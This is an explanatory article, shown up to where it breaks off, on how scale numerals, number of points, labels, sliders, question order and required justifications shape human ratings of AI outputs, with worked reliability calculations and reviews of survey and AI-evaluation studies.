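# How rating scales, question order and required explanations affect human scores of AI outputs

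## How does a judgment become a number, and what can the form change?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or comments on a student's essay. They usually give a rating, which is a point on a numerical scale, and often must also write a justification, a few words of free text on why they chose that number. Developers average the ratings, use them to compare systems and sometimes train new systems on them. Survey researchers have used rating scales for much longer, and they found that answers depend partly on how the question is asked. The points on the scale and whatever came before the question can affect the answer, and a request for reasons may too. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI outputs, because few experiments have directly tested a numerical rating followed by a written justification.

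The running example is an invented form. An evaluator (a person who scores AI outputs) reads a chatbot's answer, rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5, explains the rating in writing, and moves to the next answer.

Some real forms come close to this. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that write literature reviews. In its evaluation, three researchers read one AI-written review at a time, rated its usefulness to a newcomer from 1 to 5, and could add a comment before going on to the next. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people whose work involves giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. These evaluators rated each reply to a Reddit post on six 7-point items, then named one thing they would add or change before reading the next reply.

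The reasons can also come before the ratings. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026) showed computer science students three anonymous pieces of feedback on their own coursework, side by side: one from GPT-4, one from the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B, and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. Students picked a favourite, then answered an open question, "What is the reason you chose this response over the others?" After that, they gave six ratings, on criteria from readability to overall quality, using a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

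In the operating systems course, 61% of the 80 students preferred the small model's feedback, 24% the human's and 15% GPT-4's. The small model also got the best ratings for overall quality. Its feedback may have been better, but the students had to choose a favourite and defend the choice in writing before they rated anything. Liu and colleagues did not vary the order of the questions, so we can't tell whether the ratings would have been the same if the students had given them first.

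### Four steps from reading to number

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) gives the standard account of how people answer survey questions. It divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. On the invented form, the evaluator works out what "helpfulness" is supposed to cover, recalls whatever bears on it, weighs those things into an overall view, and picks the number that fits. Effortmark's *Book review* of the volume splits the final step into mapping the judgment onto a category and then editing the response, where people choose what to reveal.

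Earlier questions can affect an answer as early as the comprehension stage. In *Background Papers*, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people how happy they are, all things taken together. Their answers may change if the survey has just asked about their marriage. Bradburn's explanation is that people take the general question to cover only what the specific one left out, since nobody in ordinary conversation asks for the same information twice. An evaluator who has just rated accuracy might likewise read "helpfulness" as everything except accuracy. Effortmark describes a related experiment from the book, in which people's ratings of their happiness and of their satisfaction with life were more alike when the two questions were in separate questionnaires than when they were next to each other.

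At the retrieval step, the evaluator still remembers the previous chatbot answer and the faults they just wrote down about it. Having to give reasons could also send the evaluator back to the text to look for something to cite, which may bring up considerations a quick reading would have missed. It may equally favour considerations that are easy to put into words, such as a factual slip, over a vague sense that the tone is wrong. The considerations that are easier to express then carry more weight at the judgment step.

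Response format (the number of points, their labels, and so on) has its most obvious influence at the last step. The *SurveyWeave* raters had a description for every point. A 4 meant accurate and well organised but without much insight, and a 3 meant useful and largely accurate, with minor gaps. A review with real insight and one minor gap does not clearly fit either description, so two raters could hold the same opinion of it and report different numbers. On the scale of Liu and colleagues, 1 is best, so a student who overlooks this reports the opposite of what they think. Evaluators may also edit their scores at this step. For example, an evaluator who leans towards a 2 but cannot say why may put down a 3 because it needs less defending.

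On the invented form, the justification can affect the rating in three ways even though the text box comes after the number. From the second answer onward, the evaluator knows they will have to justify the number they choose. If the software allows it, they can change the number after finding that their reasons don't support it. The reasons they write for one answer can also affect how they read the next.

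The four steps do not always happen in order. Tourangeau and colleagues note that a respondent may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Someone rating a long chatbot answer may well decide on a 4 after two paragraphs, then write a justification for the score they have already chosen. The account was also developed around questions that people answer from memory, whereas an evaluator has the item on the screen.

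### Settling for good enough

All of this takes effort, and people do not always make it. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) uses Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for giving an acceptable answer with less effort than a careful answer needs. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but does each less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment and picks an answer that looks reasonable. Both lie on a continuum that ends at full effort. Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is harder and when the person is less able or less motivated to do it.

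With rating scales, the typical symptom is nondifferentiation, where the respondent picks a plausible rating and gives it to every item. Krosnick reports more of it among less educated respondents and towards the end of questionnaires. On the invented form, it would look like a 4 for answer after answer, each with "clear and helpful" in the box. Researchers often try to catch such respondents with an attention check, but the check has to be one that repeating the same rating would fail. Liu and colleagues told students at one point to give every piece of feedback a 2, and they dropped 3 of 83 responses in one course and 14 of 190 in another, but a student who had been entering 2 all along would have passed.

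Another symptom is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, evaluators rated how far they agreed with six statements about a reply. Five were favourable, and one described the reply as more focused on pleasing than on objective guidance. An evaluator inclined to agree would therefore rate every reply as both better and more sycophantic.

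This theory does not clearly predict whether requiring a justification helps. Having to explain a score might raise motivation. Krosnick notes that people acquiesce less in face-to-face interviews than on the telephone, presumably because they feel more accountable. But writing forty justifications is tiring, and fatigue lowers motivation. Both effects could occur in the same session, making ratings more careful at the start than at the end.

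### What a rating is made of

A simple model helps to keep the possible effects apart:

> reported rating = item quality + rater leniency + effect of the form + interaction of item and form + error

Item quality means only the average score an item would get from many raters on some reference form. Leniency is a rater's habit of scoring everything a bit high or low. The form effect is the amount the form raises or lowers every item's score alike, and the interaction is the part of the form's influence that differs from item to item. Error is everything else, including one rater's particular liking for one item. Some raters are probably also more sensitive to the form than others, but the model leaves this out.

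The parts of a rating are hard to separate. The three *SurveyWeave* raters had mean ratings ranging from 4.13 to 4.75, but no review had more than one rater, so the data can't show whether the rater with the highest mean was lenient or happened to rate better reviews.

For anyone comparing AI systems, the distinction between a uniform effect and an interaction matters most. Suppose answer A is short and correct, and answer B is long and impressive with a mistake in the middle. These numbers are made up:

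| Form | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| New form adds 0.3 to every answer | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| New form adds 0.1 to A and takes 0.6 from B | 3.5 | 3.2 |

A uniform effect shifts both scores equally, so B stays ahead by 0.4. In the last row A wins, which might happen if a required justification made evaluators notice the mistake or made it the easiest thing to write about. An interaction reverses a ranking only if it favours the lower-scoring item by more than the original gap, so close contests are most at risk.

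A uniform effect preserves rankings if evaluators rated all the items on the same form. But a team that rates last year's chatbot on one form and this year's on another can mistake the change of form for progress, and so can a team with a fixed rule such as "release if the mean is above 4". The ends of the scale also limit uniform effects. In *SurveyWeave*, 88% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and a form that raised every judgment could not raise the scores already at 5. Lower-scoring items would catch up, so the data would show an interaction even though the form had shifted people's judgments uniformly.

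Kumar and colleagues found something close to a reversal when they had evaluators rank replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-run benefit. Among comments that an AI had polished, those by humans came first in one ranking and those by GPT-4o came first in the other. They conclude that small changes in how people are asked for a preference can shift the rankings of models. That is fair as practical advice, but the result doesn't cleanly isolate an effect of the form, because the two questions are about different things and a reply can be better at one than the other.

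To isolate the form's effect, researchers use a split-ballot experiment, in which they keep the question's subject fixed and randomly assign people to different versions of the questionnaire. Half the evaluators might get the invented form and half the same form without the text box, with both groups rating the same chatbot answers. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the form. The difference between the groups' overall means is the uniform effect. If the difference varies between answers, there is also an interaction, though detecting one takes far more ratings. Researchers can instead have each person use every version. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales, in random order. This cancels out each person's leniency,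 but people may remember what they gave an item last time.

### Agreement in order and agreement in number

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement can be repeated with the same result. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) expresses it as true variance divided by the sum of true variance and error variance. If the real differences between items have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. Validity is whether the rating measures what it is meant to measure. If all evaluators reward length and call it helpfulness, their ratings can be very reliable but not very valid.

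People often check reliability with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two raters, and this can mislead. Let one rater give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another give the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet they never once agree on a number. Absolute agreement, the degree to which raters give the same numbers and not merely the same ordering, needs a different statistic. The usual one is an intraclass correlation (ICC). For the reliability of a single rater, Li and colleagues give it as

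$$\text{ICC} = \frac{I - E}{I + (k-1)E + (k/n)(R - E)}$$

with *n* items and *k* raters. The capital letters are mean squares, which measure how much the ratings vary between items (*I*), between raters (*R*), and in ways that neither explains (*E*).

In the example, the items average 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the overall mean is 3. The squared distances from that mean add up to 5, which is multiplied by the two raters and divided by three (one less than the number of items) to give 3.33 for the items. The raters average 2.5 and 3.5, and the same procedure gives 2. The differences between items and between raters account for all the variation in the scores, so the error term is 0. The ICC is then 3.33 / (3.33 + ½ × 2) = 3.33/4.33, or about 0.77, and it falls short of 1 only because one rater is more lenient than the other.

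The two rows of numbers could also be one group's average ratings on two forms, and then 0.77 would describe a purely uniform effect of the form. For a pair of rows with some reversals, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3, absolute agreement is 0.67, only somewhat lower, although two neighbouring pairs have changed places. The correlation reflects the reversals more clearly, falling from 1 to 0.6.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both the absolute-agreement ICC and a "consistency" ICC, which ignores constant differences between raters. If the consistency ICC is clearly larger, as in the first example (1 against 0.77), there is a systematic shift between raters.

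Koo and Li suggest reading intraclass correlation values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. They apply these bands to the confidence interval, not to the estimate alone. They also advise using at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. Two raters scoring four answers provide enough data to calculate the correlation, but not enough to draw a conclusion from it.

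Satisficing makes all such figures harder to interpret. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned students and paid online respondents to survey formats of presumably different difficulty. It predicts that satisficing will artificially raise internal consistency, the degree to which one person's answers to related questions go together. Someone who enters the same number for readability, detail and helpfulness makes the three look like one well-measured quality. Satisficing can also lower measured agreement between raters. If one evaluator gives every chatbot answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 3, the scores show no difference between the answers, and the ICC is 0.

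## How do the points, numerals and labels of a scale change survey answers?

Survey researchers have varied numerals, labels and the number of points more or less one at a time, so their experiments are the best evidence on what each part of a response format does. Participants rated shops, politicians, freelancers they had hired and their own lives, but none rated AI outputs.

### Numerals

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed each person a ladder with eleven rungs, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for some people, chosen at random, and −5 to +5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of the first group chose one of the bottom six rungs (0 to 5), compared with 13%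 of the second group (−5 to 0). When the second group's answers were converted to the 0 to 10 scale, their mean was 7.3, compared with 6.4 for the first group.

Schwarz and colleagues tested whether signed numerals raise ratings because people dislike giving themselves a negative number. They had 101 students fill in an anonymous questionnaire about either their own lives or their parents'. Ratings of the students' own success averaged 5.96 with the plain numerals and 7.38 with the signed ones. Ratings of the parents' success averaged 7.04 and 8.13, and the two effects did not differ significantly. So this dislike can't be the main explanation, unless people equally dislike giving their parents a negative number.

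Schwarz and colleagues think that respondents use the numerals to work out what the bottom label means. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it is numbered 0, but outright failure when it is numbered −5. Someone with no great successes or failures therefore belongs fairly low on the scale that starts at 0 and near the middle of the one that starts at −5. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answer to a question about satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had picked −4, and 1.0 if he had picked the same point numbered 1. The sample is tiny, but the students had no reason to flatter themselves because they were judging someone else.

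On the invented form, an evaluator could read "not at all helpful" as useless if it is numbered 0 and as harmful if it is numbered −5. Most chatbot answers are not harmful, so evaluators might rarely use the negative half of the signed scale.

The effect also appears when people judge others. Schwarz et al. (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, asked respondents how highly they thought of several politicians, and every politician was rated higher on the −5 to +5 scale. The effect appeared by telephone as well as by mail, so people don't need to see the numerals to be influenced by them. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which is mainly about how language models score texts, cites a 2007 study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which numbering seven points −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

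The most recent large experiment found the opposite. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive" on either a 0 to 10 scale or a signed scale, which runs from negative to positive numbers. The signed scale gave lower means on all five questions, though the differences were small (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations). On the question about the effect on people in the world, 82% of those with the signed scale chose a point below the middle, compared with 71% of those with the 0 to 10 scale.

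It is well established that numerals can change answers, but the direction seems to depend on the subject, so a team can't correct for the numerals with a fixed adjustment. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that on a grave subject people welcome minus signs as a way to show how serious they think it is. They proposed this after seeing the results and had no other topic to test it on. Signed numerals don't seem to always push people further towards the side they already favour. In a 1995 experiment that Bottoni and Aizpurua describe, signed numerals raised ratings of how entertaining television adverts are compared with the programmes, though presumably most people prefer the programmes.

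The effect also occurs without negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a test in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, renumbered a seven-point left-right scale from 0–6 to 1–7. With the new numbering, fewer people chose the midpoint, and answers moved towards the lower end.

### How many points?

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate five aspects of the service in a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used eleven scales in random order. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 points, with labels only at the ends, and the other had people write a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. Respondents also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100, and the last three columns below give their average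 ratings.

| Points | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | Ease | Speed | Lets people express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

The best number of points on a scale depends on the criterion. Three points are quickest, five are easiest, and a 0 to 100 scale gives people the most room to express themselves. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between a person's ratings on two occasions, peaks at eight or nine points (0.94). These results make sense because a two-point scale leaves little to decide, which is quick but frustrating, while on a 101-point scale someone may write 73 one week and 78 a fortnight later without having changed their mind.

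Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and doubt that five-point scales deserve their popularity. Their data only weakly support this doubt, because the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other in test-retest reliability. The case against scales with two, three or four points is stronger. The validity results may have favoured the 101-point scale, because the "overall rating" in the table was also a 0 to 100 rating in the same questionnaire.

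Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, gave each respondent only one scale length, because people who fill in eleven versions of the same questions might remember their earlier answers. Telephone interviewers asked three groups from the general public, 735 people in all, eight questions on a five-, seven- or ten-point scale. After rescaling to ten points, the five-point and seven-point means were the same, and the ten-point mean was 0.3 points lower (p = 0.04). The spread and shape of the answers hardly differed.

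None of this shows how much of a rating is opinion and how much is habit. If an evaluator refuses on principle to use the top point, they will still refuse next week, so the habit raises test-retest reliability. It also makes their ratings of different things more alike than their opinions of those things.

Researchers use a multitrait-multimethod design to separate the two. The same people answer questions about several things (the traits) in more than one response format (the methods). If answers about different things resemble each other more within a format than across formats, the extra resemblance comes from the format. The usual model has two equations:

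$$Y = rT + e \qquad\qquad T = vF + mM$$

*Y* is a person's reported answer, and *T* is its stable part, which would recur if the person answered again in the same format. *F* is the person's opinion, *M* is their way of using that format, and *e* is random error. If every variable except the error has a variance of 1, then *r*² is the reliability. The validity, *v*², is the share of the stable part that comes from the opinion, and *m*² = 1 − *v*² is the share that comes from the method. Multiplying reliability by validity gives the question's "quality", which is the share of all variation in the answers that reflects people's opinions.

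Revilla, Saris and Krosnick applied this to agree-disagree questions in the European Social Survey in a 2014 study. The working-paper version, *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (2009), used more than 45,000 interviews from 23 countries. Everyone answered twelve questions on subjects such as immigration and their own lives. About an hour later, they were randomly assigned to one of three sets of formats and answered the same questions again. This split-ballot version of the design spares respondents from answering in every format.

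Average quality was 0.53 on five-point scales, 0.39 on seven-point scales and 0.38 on eleven-point scales. Between five and seven points, reliability stayed at 0.72 but validity fell from 0.75 to 0.56. People were just as consistent on the seven-point scale, but more of that consistency came from their personal way of using the scale.

Adding points to a scale can make worse data look better by raising the correlation between answers. Revilla and colleagues give the example of two opinions whose true correlation is 0.4. With five points, the observed correlation is 0.39, of which the opinions contribute 0.21 (0.4 × 0.533) and the shared method contributes 0.18 (0.717 × (1 − 0.753)). With seven points, the observed correlation rises to 0.48, but the opinions contribute only 0.16 and the method contributes 0.32. If evaluators score accuracy and helpfulness on the same scale, some of the correlation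 between the two scores may also come from how each evaluator uses the scale.

The five-point scales had a label on every point and the longer ones only at the ends, which weakens the comparison. Revilla and colleagues estimate from earlier research that full labels would raise the seven-point scale only to 0.42, but they did not test this. They also limit their advice to agree-disagree questions. For questions that name the quality directly ("How helpful was this answer?"), they expect more points to be better, which would fit Preston and Colman's results.

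Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, use simulations to show how studies of scale length could disagree. When they kept the random error the same for every length, reliability rose with the number of points and then levelled off. When they let the error grow with the number of points, because people can't tell neighbouring points apart, reliability rose to a peak and then fell. The position of the peak depends on how fast the error grows, which nobody knows for a new task, so a team can't use the simulations to choose a length.

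In most of this research, scales with only two or three points lose information, and adding points beyond about seven gains little. There is no good evidence that any one number between five and ten is best.

### Words on the points

A scale can have numbers alone, labels at the two ends, or a label on every point. Revilla and colleagues review several studies that conflict on whether labelling every point helps. One found that full labels made seven-point scales more reliable, another found lower reliability, and a third found no difference. A synthesis of many experiments estimated that full labels raise the reliability coefficient by 0.033 and very slightly reduce validity.

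Wording can matter far more. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) analysed an experiment on an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. For 90 days in 2018, the marketplace added an optional private question to the feedback form clients complete after a job. It randomly assigned each client to one of six versions of the question or to a form without it. The analysis included about 59,000 clients who were assigned one of the six versions.

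Two of the versions used the question "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" One offered the numbers 0 to 5, and the other offered six descriptions, from "Terrible" and "Mediocre" up to "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!" The mean rating was 4.59 with the numbers and 3.65 with the descriptions, when these were scored from 0 to 5. The top rating made up 80.6% of ratings on the numerical version and at most 35.8% on any verbal version.

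The verbal labels might have reduced top ratings only by making clients harsher, so Garg and Johari tested whether the ratings were more informative by checking whether clients hired the same freelancer again. Freelancers who received a 5 on the numerical scale were 1.18 times as likely as average to get more work from that client. In a version that asked clients to compare freelancers, those rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. Rehiring is a rough measure, since a client may have no more work to offer, but it reflects what clients did rather than another rating. The verbal scales were more informative because they distinguished excellent freelancers from acceptable ones, which a 5 on the numerical scale did not do.

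Labels that lean towards praise don't always work best. Garg and Johari also had about 500 online workers rate ten short paragraphs adapted from English-test essays that experts had already scored, a task much closer to rating a chatbot's answers. Each worker got one of five sets of labels. The set that leaned towards praise, from "Fair" to "Phenomenal", did worst, as it would take the most ratings to put the paragraphs in the right order. The best set was "Abysmal, Awful, Bad, Excellent, Phenomenal".

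The difference probably comes from what people were rating. Most of the freelancers were good, so clients needed several words for degrees of good. The paragraphs were spread evenly from bad to good, and on the praising scale "Fair" had to cover everything poor. The *SurveyWeave* evaluators rarely went below a 4, so they might have needed finer distinctions at the top, while a team testing a chatbot that often fails would need them lower on the scale.

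### Midpoints, direction and agreement

People mean different things by the middle of a scale. A 3 out of 5 on the invented form could mean that the answer was average, that its merits and faults balanced, or that the evaluator didn't know how to rate it. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, note that people asked how often they do something assume that the middle of the scale represents the average person. By analogy, an evaluator might give a 3 to an answer that seems typical of chatbots, even though a typical answer in 2026 may be very good.

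The numeral on the midpoint matters too. In the climate survey, people chose 5 on the 0 to 10 scale more often than they chose 0 on the signed scale. Bottoni and Aizpurua attribute this to 5 looking like a moderate position and 0 looking like no effect or no opinion. Preston and Colman's data give no sign that scales with a midpoint (an odd number of points) are better or worse than scales without one. Test-retest reliability was 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for five, six, seven and eight points.

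Direction matters because people tend to read from one end and may stop early. In one of the marketplace versions, the six verbal options appeared in random order, so each position in the list would have got 16.7% of the choices if position made no difference. The first got 25.2%, the second 17.3%, and the others about 14% each. Garg and Johari think that up to 10–13% of clients may have picked the first option without reading the list, or that many read until they found one that roughly fitted, both of which would be satisficing.

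A shuffled list is an extreme case, because people can guess the later options on an ordinary scale. Even so, answers on ordinary scales can shift towards whichever end comes first, and this effect tends to be stronger on longer scales. People also expect the top option to be the most desirable, so a list that starts with the worst option may mislead them.

Besides encouraging acquiescence, agree-disagree questions can lead people with opposite views to give the same answer. Revilla and colleagues give the example "Immigration is bad for the economy". People may disagree because they think immigration is good, or because they think it is extremely bad and find the statement too mild. With "This reply is helpful", an evaluator has to turn a degree of helpfulness into a degree of agreement, and people may do this differently. "How helpful is this reply?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely",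 avoids this step. Revilla and colleagues cite earlier work, covering several topics and many countries, in which direct questions like this had about 20% higher quality than agree-disagree questions.

### Sliders

A slider is in effect a scale with about a hundred points, so the doubts about very long scales also apply to it. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison in which a slider version of a personality questionnaire did worse than a six-option version on several measures of validity.

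The starting position of a slider creates another difficulty. If the handle starts at 50 and the evaluator leaves it there, nobody can tell whether this is a judgment or a lack of effort. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) faced a similar problem when they had people arrange sliders along a line. They randomized the starting positions so that no default layout could influence everyone in the same way, and corrected the results for people who had not moved the sliders far enough. Random starts are sensible on a rating form too, because they stop the starting point from pushing all ratings in the same direction, although it can still influence individual ratings.

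A slider's maximum can also influence answers. The polling company YouGov used a slider to ask how much people would need to be paid to take part in an activity where they discussed their political opinions. It randomly set the maximum at $50, $100 or $200, and the average answer rose with each higher maximum. Evaluators may rely on the ends of the scale even more when they score helpfulness, because a helpfulness point, unlike a dollar, has no meaning outside the scale.

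### Why rescaling does not make two scales equivalent

Teams often convert ratings to a common range of 0 to 100. For a scale that starts at 1 and has *k* points, the formula is

$$\text{rescaled rating} = 100 \times \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{k - 1}$$

A 4 out of 5 becomes 75. On a seven-point scale no rating becomes 75, since a 5 gives 66.7 and a 6 gives 83.3. Suppose, as an idealised case, that an evaluator has exact opinions of three chatbot answers on a range from 0 to 100 and always picks the nearest point:

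| | Opinion | Five points, rescaled | Seven points, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Answer B | 65 | 75 | 66.7 |
| Answer C | 85 | 75 | 83.3 |
| Mean | 70 | 66.7 | 72.2 |

The opinions are the same in both columns, but B ties with C on the five-point scale and with A on the seven-point scale. The means differ by more than 5. With many varied answers, the rounding errors in the mean would largely cancel out, which may be why Dawes found no difference between five-point and seven-point scales. Averaging does not recover the lost distinctions between individual answers.

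Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, estimated a conversion from data. They had 227 people rate the same services on both five and seven points, and arrived at

$$\text{seven-point rating} = 1.47 \times \text{five-point rating} - 0.40$$

The fitted equation converts a 4 on a five-point scale to 5.48 on a seven-point scale. The 0-to-100 formula, adapted to these two scales, gives 5.5, so on average the simple method works well here. Multiplying by 7/5, another common shortcut, gives 5.6 and is further off for low ratings, since it turns a 1 into 1.4. Even the fitted equation explained only about 75% of the variation in a second set of ratings, so it is safer for converting averages than single scores.

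These conditions were also favourable because the scales differed only in length. The two ladders of Schwarz and colleagues had the same number of rungs and the same words at each end, yet their means, rescaled to 0 to 100, are 64 and 73. Rescaling is based on the assumption that matching rungs are equivalent, but respondents did not treat them that way.

Rescaling, like averaging, assumes that all the steps on a scale are equally large. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by asking British and American adults to use sliders to show how far apart the points of a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale were for them. On an index from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range), the average was about 0.17. When they reanalysed published research on wellbeing, they found that plausible departures from equal steps could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the results. Comparisons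 of the relative sizes of two effects were more sensitive to such departures.

For AI evaluation, the assumption matters most when two systems get different mixtures of ratings. Suppose one chatbot gets two 4s and another gets a 3 and a 5, so both average 4. If evaluators feel that the step from 4 to 5 is 1.5 times as large as the step from 3 to 4 (say 1.2 against 0.8), the second chatbot is ahead by 0.2. But if, for every point on the scale, one chatbot's share of ratings at or above that point is at least as large as the other's, no change in the size of the steps can put it behind.

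## Does the scale change how people rate AI outputs?

The study most similar to these survey experiments is by Li and colleagues. Twelve graduate students scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, without giving reasons. Six language models also scored the items, because Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find the scale on which such "AI judges" agree best with people.

### Three ranges of numbers

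The 150 items came from six standard test sets, or benchmarks, with 25 from each. The students, all volunteers, judged how similar two sentences were, how toxic a text was, how sound a moral decision was, how truthful an answer was, and how good a chatbot's answer or a summary was. Sessions for different scales were about a week or more apart, each with the items in a new random order.

| Scale | Reliability of the students' mean score | Agreement between the students' mean and the models' mean |
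|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

Both columns are intraclass correlations for absolute agreement. The reliabilities look excellent, but they describe the average of twelve people, and few teams can pay twelve people to read every chatbot answer. If *P* is the reliability of the mean of *k* raters, the reliability of one rater is

$$\frac{P}{k - (k-1)P}$$

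This gives 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student on the three scales, which is only moderate.

Li and colleagues conclude that agreement between people and AI judges is highest on a 0 to 5 scale and lowest on a 0 to 10 scale. They give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the 0 to 5 scale's agreement score of 0.853 at about 0.80 to 0.89, which just includes the score for 0 to 10. The differences between scales are probably more certain than this suggests, because the same items were rated on every scale.

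The small sample of six male and six female students is a bigger worry. The reliability of the women's mean was nearly the same on the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales (0.933 and 0.932), while the men's fell from 0.904 to 0.836. One or two men who used the 0 to 10 scale unusually could have caused most of that drop.

The results also vary by task:

| Task (benchmark) | Students' reliability: 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 | Agreement with models: 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 |
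|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.978, 0.951, 0.976 | 0.905, 0.878, 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.953, 0.932, 0.942 | 0.862, 0.832, 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.949, 0.947, 0.948 | 0.891, 0.843, 0.857 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.881, 0.834, 0.826 | 0.565, 0.404, 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899, 0.895, 0.862 | 0.517, 0.570, 0.470 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.930, 0.943, 0.963 | 0.582, 0.463, 0.567 |

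Only the chatbot answers and summaries, 50 of the 150 items, resemble what evaluators usually score. The ToxiGen texts are also machine-written, but the students rated how hateful they were, not how well a system had performed a task. No scale was consistently best for chatbot answers and summaries. The students agreed with each other most on the 0 to 5 scale for chatbot answers and on 0 to 100 for summaries. The models' scores were closest to the students' on 0 to 10 for chatbot answers and on 0 to 5 for summaries. With 25 items per task, these figures are also very uncertain. By the same rough calculation, the 0.517 could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.75.

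The pooled agreement of 0.853 is much higher than the figures for chatbot answers and summaries because an intraclass correlation measures disagreement relative to how much the items differ. On the 0 to 5 scale, the students' and models' mean scores were slightly closer for chatbot answers, differing by 8.5% of the scale's length, than for sentence pairs, where they differed by 10.2%. The correlation for chatbot answers is still far lower, because the answers varied less in quality and so a small gap had a larger effect. A team that scores only chatbot answers can expect agreement near the lower figures.

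Li and colleagues also let the students use fractions on every scale. For the chatbot answers, the instructions allowed one decimal place, so even the 0 to 5 scale had 51 possible scores. A student torn between a 4 and a 5 could enter 4.5, which an evaluator using the invented form can't do. The experiment therefore tests the range of numbers and provides little evidence about whether a form should have five points or ten.

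The study by Li and colleagues also doesn't show whether people score the same answer higher on one scale than on another. They measured consistency across the scales only for the models, where it averaged 0.96 for moral decisions but 0.74 for chatbot answers. Even if they had measured it for the students, the students could have remembered their earlier scores, making the scales look more alike.

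The evidence is better for AI raters than for people. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, five models scored 11,700 texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its range or whether it had negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average. About 20% of the texts moved from one third of the scale to another, and giving the models a detailed rubric did not help. People may be more or less sensitive to these changes, and a large split-ballot experiment with chatbot answers could test this.

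### Choosing instead of scoring

Evaluators can also compare outputs and say which is better. Leniency then matters much less, because a strict evaluator and a generous one can prefer the same answer even if they would score it differently.

*Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), an early comparison of the two methods, used words and short phrases rather than AI outputs. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. In the rating version, they scored each term from −4 to 4. When some workers rated the same term again, between a few minutes and a few days later, they gave a different score 37% of the time. These changed scores differed from the originals by 1.27 points on average.

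In the other version, called best-worst scaling, a worker saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two picks give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the pair of middle terms. A term's score is the share of its appearances in which workers picked it as most positive minus the share in which they picked it as most negative. If workers see a term 80 times and pick it as most positive 40 times and most negative 4 times, it scores 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

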